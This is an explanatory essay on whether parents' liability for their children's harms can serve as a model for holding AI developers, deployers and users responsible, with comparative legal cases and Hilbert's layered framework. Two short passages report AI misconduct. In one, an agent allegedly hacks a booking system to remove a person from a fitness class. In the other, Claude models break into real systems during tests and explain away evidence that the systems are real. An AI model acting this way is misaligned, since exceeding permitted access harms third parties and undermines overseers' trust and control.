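# Robots as children: parental liability as a model for responsibility for AI

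## Where does the comparison of robots with children come from, and what did Peter Asaro argue?

The comparison of robots with children comes from the ethics and law of technology. It owes most to the philosopher Peter Asaro, of The New School in New York, who returned to it several times from 2006 onwards. A small child can injure a playmate, but it makes little sense to sue or punish the child, and legal systems have long had rules on when the parents must pay instead. Autonomous machines, meaning robots and AI systems that act without a human directing each step, pose a similar problem. The comparison treats the people who build, supply or use the machine like the child's parents. When they would have to pay depends on which country's law on parents is followed, since some countries make parents pay only for their own carelessness and others make them pay however careful they were.

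In the mid-1980s, a machinist at a company in Michigan walked into the working area of an industrial robot, and its arm pinned him to a safety pole and killed him. McNally and Inayatullah, in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, described the death as an industrial accident that better robot vision and more careful programming might have prevented. If the robot had instead kept learning after its installation, and had arrived at a movement that no engineer gave it and nobody at the factory had seen before, the man's family could not sue the robot, because it would own nothing and have no standing in court. The maker could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it had no way to foresee the movement.

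The family would sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation. Most such claims rest on negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, as employers pay for employees, even if the party paying was not at fault. Product liability covers harm from defective goods and can be strict or based on negligence. All of these need a defendant who is a legal person, meaning a human being or a body, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties and be sued. The robot is only a causal agent, meaning that its actions have effects, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible for them.

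Philosophers use the term responsibility gap, which Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, for cases where a machine causes harm and no human seems properly to blame. The developer who built and trained the system, the deployer who offered it for a purpose and the user who gave it instructions can each say, with some justification, that the harmful act was not theirs. Much of the debate has concerned weapons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* sets out the objection that if an autonomous military robot caused a wrongful death, nobody would be morally responsible, including the programmers, the commanders and the machine, so there would be no one to punish. Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) states this objection most fully. But victims can still be compensated when no one is to blame, because a court can order a company to pay a widow without finding anyone there morally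 at fault. Parental liability belongs to the law of compensation, which is much of its appeal as a model for AI.

### Turing and Lehman-Wilzig

Alan Turing compared machines with children in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He suggested that, rather than write a program to imitate an adult mind, one might write a simpler "child machine" and educate it, partly by reward and punishment. His proposal was about teaching and did not address liability for the machine's mistakes. He also remarked that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, and this ignorance later made such machines difficult for the law to deal with.

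The legal comparison dates from Lehman-Wilzig's *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (1981), in which he looked for existing legal categories that might fit harmful AI, thinking mainly of crimes by "humanoid" machines. According to McNally and Inayatullah, he considered six: product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, diminished capacity, children, and agency (the law on acting for someone else). The order runs roughly from thing to person. Lehman-Wilzig thought the step from product to dangerous animal was the critical one. It changes little about who pays, but it credits the machine with something like consciousness, and he expected the later steps to follow inevitably.

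Diminished capacity covers people who are legally independent but less able than others to initiate actions or to understand the consequences at the time. In a later restatement, Lehman-Wilzig (2007) used this category to argue that the law might one day see an AI as fully "human" and still give it fewer rights, if there were an objective reason for the difference. He treated children as a special case of diminished capacity for two reasons. First, intelligence and the ability to make decisions are clearly separate in a child. Second, children have gained protection over the centuries by losing legal autonomy. Medieval Europe punished them nearly as adults and let them work for a living, and their lives improved as the law took such "rights" away. Lehman-Wilzig concluded that the law should go slowly and let a machine's rights and obligations grow with its capabilities.

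Lehman-Wilzig uses childhood as a model for the machine's own legal status, not for parental liability. He discusses who pays for harm under slavery instead. He reports that Jewish law did not make masters liable for injuries their slaves caused, because slaves could understand the consequences of their actions, and that Roman law accepted this reasoning for crimes but not for civil claims. In 1981 he found agency a better fit than childhood. He called it "already tailor-made" for the humanoid, because the law lets almost anyone who can do the task act as an agent, even an infant or a slave.

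### Asaro's continuum

Asaro began with ethics in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), which opens with a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people and has to obey one. Humans settle such conflicts for themselves, but a robot is built, so its designers must choose how it decides. Asaro argues that even if a robot could learn ethical rules, the designer of the learning method would still be responsible for how well the method worked.

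In Asaro's terms, all robots are causal agents, but a moral agent also chooses its actions and bears responsibility for them. He proposes a continuum from simple tools to full moral autonomy, rather than a division between amoral and moral agents. Children are his main evidence that society already recognises points in between. They cannot sign contracts or buy tobacco and alcohol, and we do not hold them fully responsible for what they do. He then describes some stages for robots. A robot has "moral significance" if its decisions have moral weight, even if it makes them without thought, like a roll of dice. It has "moral intelligence" once its designers build in some ethical reasoning, and "dynamic moral intelligence" once it can learn new ethical lessons. None of these amounts to full moral agency, which might require consciousness, a capacity for pain or the ability to reflect on one's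 own moral judgements.

Asaro's 2006 paper also mentions parents, in a single sentence near the beginning. He writes that a robot might someday develop so far that its designers are no longer responsible for its actions, just as parents are generally not responsible for the actions of a grown child. He thought this was a long way off.

In the meantime he wanted robot ethics to start from law, because there is no generally accepted moral theory, whereas courts do "a pretty good job" of settling who is responsible for what. He also thought legal requirements would probably be the first thing to force engineers to build ethical robots. And the law already has ways of dividing responsibility among many parties, which matters because Asaro sees a robot as one part of a "socio-technical system" that includes its designers, manufacturers and users. In a self-driving car, for example, the designers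 of the automated driver take over the responsibility for using a dangerous technology that falls mostly on the driver of an ordinary car. In a later version of the paper, Asaro concludes that legal liability is probably the most useful framework, in part because it can deal with "quasi-moral agents", his term for those in the middle of the continuum.

In the 2006 paper, Asaro also expects "great temptations" to treat robots as moral agents too early, which would let people escape responsibility for what they do through robots. This warning is in slight tension with the continuum, since placing a robot partway along it, beside the child, lets the robot's makers disown whatever share of responsibility goes to the robot. The parental comparison avoids this problem only if it separates how far the machine has developed from who is liable for what it does. Parents, for example, may have to pay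 for a window their toddler broke even if the bad behaviour was entirely the toddler's own.

Asaro discussed the law in "Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective", a paper for a workshop on robot ethics in Rome in April 2007. He repeated the argument for starting with law before anyone has settled which moral theory is right. He later cited the paper for the point that, under product liability law, manufacturers of mass-produced robots are already legally responsible for harm those robots do to the public. That law may well be enough for the case of the robot arm in Michigan.

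### "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn"

In 2012 Asaro published a chapter under this title in *Robot Ethics*, a collection from MIT Press. Lin, in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, lists it in the part on law. The title plays on a remark by Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England. In the version printed by Fortune (2015), Thurlow asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it has "no soul to be ...". A robot has a body that can be kicked, locked up or taken apart, but the title suggests that there is still nobody inside to punish.

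Asaro outlined the chapter's argument again in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016). Product liability covers a machine that behaves as its design would lead one to expect. For a machine that acts more independently, the closest rule is the one on employees. If a driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, the employer pays. If the driver has taken the van to visit a friend, which lawyers call a frolic, the driver pays. This second part of the rule doesn't work for a robot on a frolic, because the robot has no money and nobody can sue it.

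One might then make the robot a legal person, as the law has done with corporations. Asaro replies that this "does not really solve the problem". It is unclear whether the legal person would be a single running program or all copies of the program together. It is also unclear how to punish it. In slides for a talk, *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Asaro (2017) lists retribution, deterrence and a "feedback signal" for reform as the purposes of punishment, and separates all three from compensation. Retribution seems to need someone who can deserve it, and reform does not need a trial because engineers can correct the program.

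The article in Fortune draws a different conclusion from Thurlow's remark. It argues that people, corporations and "synthetic intellects" all have goals, and that punishment works by interfering with those goals, as prison does. A machine with a goal could therefore be punished too. This is a fair argument about deterrence, provided the machine changes its behavior to avoid having its goal blocked. But punishing the machine does not compensate the injured person, who needs a defendant with money.

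Some people still advocate legal personality for machines. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, observes that they typically argue that it would be useful and point to corporations. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues instead that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but none has to, and for now all should refrain. As long as they do refrain, the comparison with children can still start from the premise that whoever pays for the harm is not the one who caused it.

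### The liability problem

Asaro states the difficulty most precisely in his 2016 paper. He argues that two features of autonomous machines together make the usual approaches to liability fail.

The first problem is unpredictability. Product liability depends on what the manufacturer could foresee, so courts ask whether it knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person should have foreseen it, or whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. Engineers can test a system that has finished learning much as they test any other product. But a system that keeps learning after release depends on data that neither its designers nor its users can predict, and it may behave in ways its manufacturer could not have foreseen even in principle. Asaro allows that unpredictability alone does not rule out liability, since courts could hold whoever introduced it liable.

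Asaro calls the second problem causal agency without legal agency. When an ordinary product does harm, there is usually a person close by who used or maintained it. If someone uses a hammer as a weapon, that person is liable. If worn brake pads cause a crash, liability may fall on the owner who neglected them or the mechanic who fitted them badly. With an autonomous machine, there is no such person. Its unexpected behavior may come from the data it learned from, and neither the dataset nor the machine is a legal person. Asaro makes an exception for anyone who deliberately influences the data or the learning. This exception is wide, because it would seem to cover a developer that selects training data on purpose.

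Asaro calls such cases "somewhat analogous" to the way parents may be liable for the acts of small children but usually not for those of adult children, who "have learned enough about the world to become their own legal agents". He cites the 2012 chapter for his next example, the employee on a frolic, but cites nothing for the comparison with parents. An employee is a legal person from the first day of work, whereas a child becomes answerable gradually, through learning, and a learning machine might seem to do the same. But once a child has grown up, the victim can sue them. If a machine merely outgrew its makers' control, and their liability lapsed for that reason, the victim would have no one to sue. Asaro does consider machines that become legal and moral agents in their own right, and thinks that being able to treat them as legal persons would probably be "the easier problem". He sees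 the harder problem, in the near term, as compensating victims properly without stifling useful inventions.

Asaro doubts that existing rules can do this. Joint and several liability lets the victim recover everything from the richest responsible party. That works when one of them is a large company, but the company would then try to stop customers from modifying its products. The hobbyists and open-source programmers who do modify them could seldom pay for the harm. Strict liability, which the law applies to keepers of tigers, would expose makers or owners to a large and uncertain risk, so beneficial machines would arrive slowly or only in highly profitable industries. Insurance could spread the cost, but only if actuaries can estimate the danger, which probably requires making the machines more predictable first. These objections reflect Asaro's view that, in fairness, people who bear liability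 should be able to understand the risk they are taking on and have some means of controlling it.

Asaro also rejects a ban on autonomous machines, which would forfeit their benefits, and a permissive policy, which would leave some victims with nothing. He prefers to rethink agency, causation and responsibility for artificial agents, but admits that it is "not yet clear how this might work". He does not propose parental liability or include it among the policy options he weighs. The 2017 slides mention children again, listing them with slaves and animals as "diminished agents".

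Asaro's contribution to the comparison is therefore fairly small. He offered the child as a midpoint between tool and moral agent, suggested that a maker's responsibility might end as a parent's does, and drew a cautious analogy in 2016. He doesn't work out in either his 2006 or his 2016 paper who would count as the parent of a robot with a developer, a deployer and a user, or how much supervision that parent would owe. Anyone who wants a liability rule from the comparison has to take those details from the law on parents, about which Asaro claims only that parents "may be held liable".

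## When does the law make parents pay for harm their children do?

At common law, the judge-made law of England and the United States, parents do not have to pay for harm merely because their child did it. Ellington (2014), in *Boston et al. v. Athearn et al*, restated the rule for the Georgia Court of Appeals, saying that a claim against parents must rest on more than the family relationship. CACI (2003), the standard instructions for civil juries in California, start from the same rule. The rule is more lenient to parents than the law is to employers. But if a child acts as a parent's agent, for instance by making deliveries for the family shop, the parent is liable as an employer would be. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Bad parenting does not always equal tort liability*, agency is the only form of vicarious liability that can make a California parent pay the full damages.

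### Negligent supervision and negligent entrustment

Usually, the victim has to prove that the parents themselves were careless. Negligent supervision means failing to control a child whose dangerous tendency the parent knew or should have known about. American courts often take the details from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts. Under section 316, parents must take reasonable care to stop a minor child from intentionally harming others or creating an unreasonable risk of bodily harm. They owe this duty only if they know or have reason to know that they can control the child, and know or should know of the need and opportunity to do so.

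A person commits negligent entrustment by giving a dangerous thing or task to someone they know, or should know, is unfit for it. Section 390 of the second Restatement gives youth and inexperience as examples of unfitness. The rule applies to anyone who supplies the thing, so a neighbour who lends a ten-year-old an air rifle is as open to liability as a parent who does the same.

Both kinds of claim depend on notice, which means that the parents knew of a danger, or had reason to know of it, and so had a duty to act. Georgia courts have required fairly specific notice. In the cases Ellington collects, a jury could hold parents liable for a five-year-old's swing of a golf club because they knew the child had already hurt someone with one. But a child's earlier throwing of a pocket knife at a wall was not, in the court's view, notice that the child might throw a butcher knife towards a person.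 That seems too narrow, since a parent who has seen a child throw one knife has some reason to put the others away. Two school suspensions for minor scuffles were also not notice of a serious unprovoked assault.

A sufficiently dangerous object within a child's reach can put parents on notice of the risk, even without an earlier incident. A jury could find this of parents who kept a loaded pistol within reach of their 12-year-old, because a gun can injure someone by going off accidentally. A car is different, and one court did not hold a mother liable for the injuries that followed when her child secretly took the keys from her purse. She had forbidden the child to drive, and the child had never broken that rule before.

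### *Boston v. Athearn*

Parents can also receive notice after their child has begun to do harm. In May 2011 Dustin Athearn, a 13-year-old in Georgia, and a friend opened a Facebook account in the name of a classmate, Alex Boston. They used a photograph of her that Dustin had distorted to make her look fat. Some of their posts were racist or graphically sexual, and others falsely stated that she took illegal drugs and medication for mental illness. Within a day or two the account had connected with more than 70 people, including her teachers and relatives.

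The school found out on May 10, put both children in suspension and informed their parents in writing. For a week, Dustin's parents stopped him from seeing his friends after school. They did not look at the page, find out who had seen it or tell him to delete it. It stayed up and gained new readers for another 11 months, until Facebook deactivated it shortly after the Bostons sued.

The parents argued that they had no reason to expect any of this before it happened. Ellington replied that their duty to supervise Dustin's use of the computer did not end with his first post. Even if the libel was legally complete once one person had read it, each further reader could add to the injury. A jury could therefore find that the parents' inaction after May 10 had caused part of the harm. The court overturned a ruling that had ended the case before trial, but it did not itself find the parents negligent.

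The Bostons also argued that the parents had to remove the page because they owned the property where it existed. This claim failed because there was no evidence that the parents could take the page down themselves, though they could make Dustin do it. Facebook had told the Bostons that only the account's user could remove the page.

The law professor Eric Goldman was wary of the decision. In *Are Parents Liable For Their Children's Online Pranks?*, he argues that the law should keep parental liability "highly constrained", and he thinks the rest of the ruling can support the view that parents ordinarily aren't liable for their children's thoughtless behavior online. The decision is a narrow precedent because the parents had written notice of harm that was still going on, and one instruction to their son might have stopped it.

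### Parental responsibility statutes

Nearly every American state has also passed a statute that makes parents pay for some of their children's acts without proof that the parents were careless. These statutes mostly cover deliberate harm and limit how much parents owe. In California, section 1714.1 of the Civil Code applies to a minor's "willful misconduct" that injures or kills someone or damages property. The parent or guardian with custody and control is jointly and severally liable with the child, so the victim can collect from either, but the statute caps the parent's liability.

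California's limit on what a parent owes was $25,000 in 1995 and rises with consumer prices every two years. California Rules of Court's *Liability Limits of a Parent or Guardian* (2025) set it at $56,400 for each tort from July 1, 2025, and the next adjustment is due in July 2027. When a child injures someone, this statute makes the parent liable only for medical, dental and hospital expenses up to the limit, not for lost wages or pain. An insurer need not cover more than $10,000 of what the parent owes. Other California statutes cover particular settings. *Annual Adjustment to Liability Limit of Parent or Guardian* (2025), a notice to school officials, describes a separate limit for wilful misconduct that injures pupils or staff or damages school property.

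Parents' liability under section 1714.1 is in addition to any other liability, so a victim who can prove negligent supervision may recover the whole loss despite the ceiling. Hawaii makes parents liable for their children's torts without a ceiling, and so does Louisiana, whose private law derives partly from French and Spanish codes.

### Germany, Italy and France

Victims have an easier task in much of continental Europe. Section 832 of the German Civil Code presumes fault. It makes a person with a legal duty to supervise a minor liable for harm the minor unlawfully causes, unless the supervisor proves that they supervised properly or that the harm would have happened anyway. The main difference from the common law is the burden of proof, so a German victim can win a case that an American victim would lose because nobody can establish what the parents did.

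German courts, however, do not expect parents to watch their children constantly. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice rejected record companies' claim against the parents of a 13-year-old who had shared music illegally online. The parents had told him not to, and the court held that with a normally obedient child of that age, they did not have to inspect his computer unless they had a specific reason for suspicion. Such a reason would have increased their duty to supervise him, much as notice did for the Athearns.

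Article 2048 of the Italian Civil Code also presumes fault. Parents are liable for the unlawful acts of minor children who live with them unless they prove that they could not have prevented the act. Italian courts generally want proof that the parents brought the child up well, in addition to supervising properly, and they have sometimes treated a serious enough act as evidence of a bad upbringing. The presumption is hard to rebut because it is easier to prove that a parent supervised a child on a particular afternoon than that they taught the child right from wrong over many years.

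French parents could once avoid liability in a similar way, by showing that they had supervised and raised their child well. In February 1997, the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for private law, replaced this rule with strict liability in the *Bertrand* case, in which a 12-year-old on a bicycle had collided with a motorcyclist. It held that only *force majeure* (an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or resisted) or the victim's own fault could free the boy's father from liability.

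In the *Levert* case in 2001, the court went further and held that the child need not have done anything wrong either, as long as the child's act directly caused the harm. It confirmed this in full assembly the next year. A parent can thus owe damages for an accident that a careful adult could have caused in the same way without being liable. This is severe even for vicarious liability, which normally requires somebody to have committed a wrong.

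Until June 2024, when separated parents shared authority over a child, French courts held liable only the parent with whom the child habitually lived. The full assembly then ruled that both parents are liable, unless a court or public authority has placed the child in someone else's care. A father who was in another city when the child caused the harm may therefore have to pay, because his liability depends on his legal authority over the child and not on whether he could have intervened.

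### The child's own liability

Children can commit torts too. In American negligence law, courts compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. The third Restatement treats children under five as incapable of negligence. It holds older children to the adult standard when they do something dangerous that adults normally do, so a 15-year-old must drive as carefully as a reasonable adult. State rules vary. Georgia does not allow tort claims against children under 13, an age Dustin Athearn had just reached.

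A child's liability for deliberate harm depends on what the child knew or intended. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court held that he was liable for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. The trial judge then found that he had known this and awarded her $11,000.

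Under the German civil code, children under seven are not liable, and those under ten are not liable for accidents with motor vehicles or trains unless they acted intentionally. Above those ages and until 18, a child is liable only if they had enough insight to recognise responsibility for the act. If a child escapes liability for lack of insight and the victim cannot recover from a supervisor, a court may still order the child to pay something when fairness requires it, which in practice means when the child has money. Italian law sets no age, and liability depends on whether the child could understand and control the act. In France, since decisions of 1984, courts can find even a very young child at fault without asking whether the child understood.

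The practical reason for suing the parents is that few children can pay a large judgment. Children have no wages and seldom own much, and a family's liability insurance may exclude harm they caused on purpose. German law allows 30 years to enforce a judgment, so a child may still have to pay as an adult, but a claim on a 12-year-old's future earnings is little help to a victim who needs a roof repaired this winter.

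Parents stop being liable for a child's new acts when the child comes of age, at 18 in most American states and in all three European countries. Emancipation, the legal release of a minor from parental authority, can end their liability sooner. The California Family Code ends parents' imputed liability for the torts of an emancipated minor, but preserves liability based on agency or on the state's vehicle laws. A French court can emancipate a minor at 16, and the parents are then no longer automatically liable for later harm. Emancipation does not remove their liability for earlier acts. Negligent entrustment does not depend on parenthood, so a mother who lends her car to her 30-year-old son, knowing he is drunk, can be liable if he crashes.

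### A loss of 200,000

Suppose a 12-year-old deliberately burns down a neighbour's empty workshop. The damage, all to property, comes to 200,000 in local currency, and the parents had supervised the child properly. How much the neighbour can recover from the parents depends on which liability rule applies.

| Rule | Recovered from the parents |
|---|---|
| Common law, with no statute | 0 |
| California, section 1714.1 | $56,400 |
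| Germany, presumed fault | €0, if the parents prove proper supervision |
| Italy, presumed fault | €0, if they also prove a good upbringing; otherwise €200,000 |
| France, strict liability | €200,000 |

In California, the neighbour would have to seek the other $143,600 from the child. A German court would very probably also hold the child liable for the full amount, since most 12-year-olds know they must not set fire to buildings, but the neighbour might wait years for the money. The French neighbour is much better off, and the French parents may not be ruined. Household policies in France commonly include family liability cover, and under the Insurance Code an insurer that covers the parents' liability must pay no matter how serious the child's fault was.

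The differences between countries nearly disappear if the parents were careless. If they left matches lying around when they knew the child had been lighting fires, they could owe the full 200,000 under every rule in the table.

### When parents commit a crime

Prosecutors have recently gone further and charged parents with crimes after their children killed people. The leading case followed a shooting in Michigan on November 30, 2021, when Ethan Crumbley, aged 15, shot dead four students at Oxford High School. Murray (2023), in *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley*, set out the evidence for the state's Court of Appeals before any trial. Ethan had texted his mother that he was seeing a demon in the house, and he told a friend that he had asked his parents for medical help and they had refused. Four days before the shooting, his father bought a pistol, which his mother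 described online as Ethan's Christmas present.

On the morning of the shooting, a teacher found that Ethan had drawn a similar gun and a bleeding body on a worksheet and had written "Help me". A school counselor called his parents in and recommended that they get him treatment that day. They said they had to go back to work, and Ethan stayed at school. They didn't mention the pistol, which was in his backpack, and neither they nor the school staff looked inside the bag.

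The state charged both parents with involuntary manslaughter, which here meant causing death through gross negligence, without intent to kill. One theory was that they had left the gun and ammunition where their son could get them. The other was that they had failed to take reasonable care to control him. The wording of that second charge closely follows section 316 of the Restatement, but it alleged that the Crumbleys knew control was necessary, while the Restatement also covers parents who only should have known.

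The parents' main defence before trial was about causation, since someone else's intentional crime usually breaks the legal link between a defendant's carelessness and a death. Murray held that such a crime breaks the link only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that a jury could find this one foreseeable given what the parents knew that morning. He limited the ruling to its "unique facts" because he shared the parents' concern that prosecutors might use it against families who had far weaker warning signs.

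Riordan (2023), in a concurring opinion in *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley*, explained why such cases should be rare. Criminal guilt is personal, and neither poor parenting nor giving a troubled child access to a car, a knife or even a gun is automatically a crime. The drawing, combined with the parents' knowledge of the gun, persuaded him. The counselor had seen the same drawing but did not know that Ethan had just been given a pistol, which Riordan thought could justify the decision not to charge the counselor. The Michigan Supreme Court let the ruling stand in its order in *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley* (2023).

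In 2024, Jennifer and James Crumbley became the first American parents convicted of manslaughter for a mass shooting by their child, as Berg notes in *Michigan Court of Appeals won't hear Oxford shooter's parents' appeals separately*. Separate juries convicted them, and each received 10 to 15 years in prison. They say they knew nothing of their son's plans and saw no sign that his mental state was getting worse. In June 2025 the trial judge denied them new trials, although she found that prosecutors had wrongly failed to disclose agreements with two important witnesses, according to AP's *No new trials for Michigan school shooter's parents despite violation by prosecutors* (2025). The following month the state's supreme court denied Jennifer Crumbley's request for release during her appeal, as Michigan Public reported in *MI Supreme Court denies Jennifer Crumbley release request* (2025).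 The Court of Appeals has since declined to hear the two parents' appeals separately.

Foreseeability led to the opposite result in a Michigan case that did not involve a parent. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2024) threw out a charge against a gas-station clerk over a customer's fatal shooting of a man in the store. The judges found that the clerk could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting, so the customer's crime broke the causal link.

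Georgia has since convicted a father on more serious charges. Colin Gray gave his son the rifle that the boy, then 14, used to kill two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School in September 2024. In March 2026 a jury found Gray guilty on 27 counts, including second-degree murder, which in Georgia does not require an intent to kill. Hits FM's *Father sentenced to 15 years in prison in Georgia high school shooting* reports that the judge, Nicholas Primm, distinguished the father's acts from the son's when explaining the sentence, and told Gray that with gun locks, or with no ammunition in the house, "you wouldn't be here today". Prosecutors said Gray had supplied the gun months after law enforcement asked him to restrict his son's access to firearms.

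Not every such prosecution succeeds. Maxwell (2026), in *Grosse Pointe mother appeals dismissal of involuntary manslaughter case*, reported in August that a Michigan judge had dismissed a charge against the mother of a teenage driver who killed an 18-year-old in a 2023 crash. The victim's mother is appealing.

"Parental liability" covers several different rules. The Crumbleys and Gray went to prison because they themselves supplied a gun, left it within reach and failed to act on warnings. Their sons' guilt would not have been enough to convict them, but a French court awarding damages would need to establish only that a child in their legal charge had caused the harm.

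## What would the comparison require of developers, deployers and users?

AI companies would pay only for their own carelessness if the law treated them as the common law treats parents. A victim would have to prove that the company tested the system badly, released it too early or ignored a warning. Under the French rule, the company would pay whenever its system caused harm, even if it had tested the system well.

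American courts will probably prefer the lenient rule. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry hasn't agreed on what counts as reasonable safety practice. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court may not need to examine its software. Such inferences would bring American law a little closer to the German rule of presumed fault.

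### Who is the parent?

An AI system's developer, deployer and user each do part of what a parent does. The developer forms the system's habits through training. The deployer decides where it will work and what it can access. The user tells it what to do, and is often the only person present when it acts. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. He gave the instruction, but presumably knew much less than the developer about how the agent might carry it out.

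Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, gives the parent's role to the owner. He sketches five models for the legal treatment of AI: corporations, animals, employees, children and prisoners. Under the child model, owners would have parent-like responsibilities and would be civilly, and perhaps criminally, liable for harm a system caused in their "care". The system would start with very limited rights and gain more as it "matured", as long as it was not "naughty". Scherer doesn't say how careful an owner would have to be. His sketch suits a household robot better than a chatbot, because the customer owns the robot, while the company that runs a chatbot usually keeps control of the model.

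In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament proposed that a trainer's responsibility for a robot should increase with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. By contrast, parents stop being liable for a child's new acts when the child reaches adulthood, even though the upbringing has lasted longest by then. The Parliament's idea is closer to the view of the Italian courts, which can treat a bad upbringing as the parents' fault.

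The resolution, which asked the European Commission to propose legislation, did not become law. Most of the controversy concerned a different clause, on making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". *Apples, oranges, robots* (Pagallo 2018) recounts that experts in AI and robotics attacked that idea in an open letter in April 2018. In a policy document later that month, the Commission promised guidance on product liability and did not mention electronic personhood. A new EU directive on product liability, which takes effect in December 2026, contains no rule about the length of a robot's training.

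Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep out an agent that shops on Amazon for Perplexity's customers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a US federal appeals court held in August that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers when the agent acted on the user's behalf. The court was interpreting computer-misuse statutes at a preliminary stage of the case. Deciding who acted does not settle who should pay for damage, since parents sometimes pay for acts that are plainly their child's.

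The comparison allows for more than one parent. French law now makes separated parents liable together, and a court could treat a developer and a deployer the same way. It would then need a way to divide the cost between them.

### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, offers the most detailed method. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), published in PNAS in October, argues that responsibility for AI should follow the human intentions that shaped it. Hilbert discloses that he has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. He starts from the objective function, the measure of success that a system learns to improve on, which somebody has to choose before learning can begin. Other people then choose the training data, the setting and the instructions. Hilbert sorts these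 choices into five layers and matches each layer to a part of bringing up a child.

| Layer | Who acts | Counterpart in child-rearing |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investor, developer | Parents' basic choices of language, values and culture |
| 1. Training | Developer | Upbringing and schooling, with rewards and corrections |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | The rules of a school or club |
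| 3. Use | User | Instructions from a teacher, coach or acquaintance |
| 4. Continuing care | User, operator | Decisive correction when something starts to go wrong |

This makes the developer the parent, the deployer something like a school, and the user one of the people the child meets there. The last row is odd because it assigns stepping in when trouble starts to users and operators, although this is the clearest duty of parents under the common law. Elsewhere in the article, Hilbert says that companies must also monitor their systems after release, which is more sensible because a user may see only one conversation while the company can look for patterns across thousands.

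Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific each party's intention was. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die chooses the possible rolls and how likely each one is, but not any particular roll. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, the maker can calculate the chance of that in advance and redesign the die or warn the buyer. A clear warning may shift responsibility to a buyer who keeps rolling.

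Hilbert then asks three questions about each layer. The first, attribution, is whether the conduct belongs to this party and what the party intended, knew or should have known. The second, causation, is whether the party's choices contributed to the harm, whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The third, apportionment, is the party's share, set in proportion to the first two answers. If a court cannot separate the contributions, he would make the parties jointly and severally liable.

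### Does the chain of intention ever break?

Hilbert claims that in present systems "the chain is never broken; it is only more or less attenuated". It would break only if a system replaced its objective with one that did not derive from any human input, and he says no existing system can do this. Even when one model supplies the training signal for another, a person chose that setup. This is a good answer to a company that says its product's behavior has no human source.

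But human decisions also lie behind every hammer and, through the parents, every child. The law stops holding parents liable when the child turns 18, even though their influence continues. Liability depends on how weak the link between those decisions and the harm has become, and courts already judge that largely by asking what a defendant could have foreseen.

Tracing harm back to a developer's decision can also be very hard. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, their developer, Anthropic, investigated why one of them had explained away evidence that the systems were real. In September 2026 it reported that it could not identify a single root cause in the training. If the developer can't connect the behavior to a particular decision, an injured outsider has little chance of doing so.

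Hilbert accepts that this is a serious gap in the evidence. He suggests that when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts should presume the system was defective. The company could rebut the presumption by proving that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is close to the German rule on parents. It would help victims more than the claim about intention does, because they wouldn't have to trace anything inside the model.

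### Is parental law the template?

Hilbert treats parent and child as the most natural example of a principal and an agent, but in law parenthood and agency are different relationships. He also discusses *Boston v. Athearn* under agency law, although the claim in that case was negligent supervision.

His other example under that heading is *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), about software that screens job applicants. He describes it as a case in which a company was liable for its AI agent, but the judge had only allowed the claim to proceed, on the theory that Workday, the software company, was itself an agent of the employers. The issue was delegation, and nobody was in a parent's position.

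Hilbert's main illustration is a parent who lends a car to a 15-year-old for driving lessons. He finds several grounds of liability in it and matches them to his layers:

- **Vicarious liability as owner of the car (layer 0).** This depends on ownership. Where the law makes owners liable for the people they allow to drive, an aunt who owned the car would be liable too.
- **Negligence in teaching the child (layer 1).** A professional driving instructor could be negligent in the same way.
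- **Negligent entrustment (layer 2).** The rule covers anyone who hands the keys to an unfit driver.
- **Negligent supervision (layer 4).** Here parenthood matters. The common law seldom requires one person to control another, and being a parent is one of the few relationships that create such a duty.

He adds strict liability for wild animals as an extreme case, but that liability depends on keeping the animal. Intention doesn't explain the strictest parental rule either, since a French father may have to pay without having intended harm or been negligent.

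Parenthood therefore adds a duty that ownership and ordinary negligence do not readily supply, the duty to keep watching something after letting it act for itself. But Kolt (2025), starting from agency law and economics, warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring may not work well for agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which act at superhuman speed and scale. A developer might argue that, like a parent with no means of controlling a child, it owed no duty to control an agent too fast for anyone to supervise. Negligent entrustment is a good reply, because the developer should not have released such an agent for risky work.

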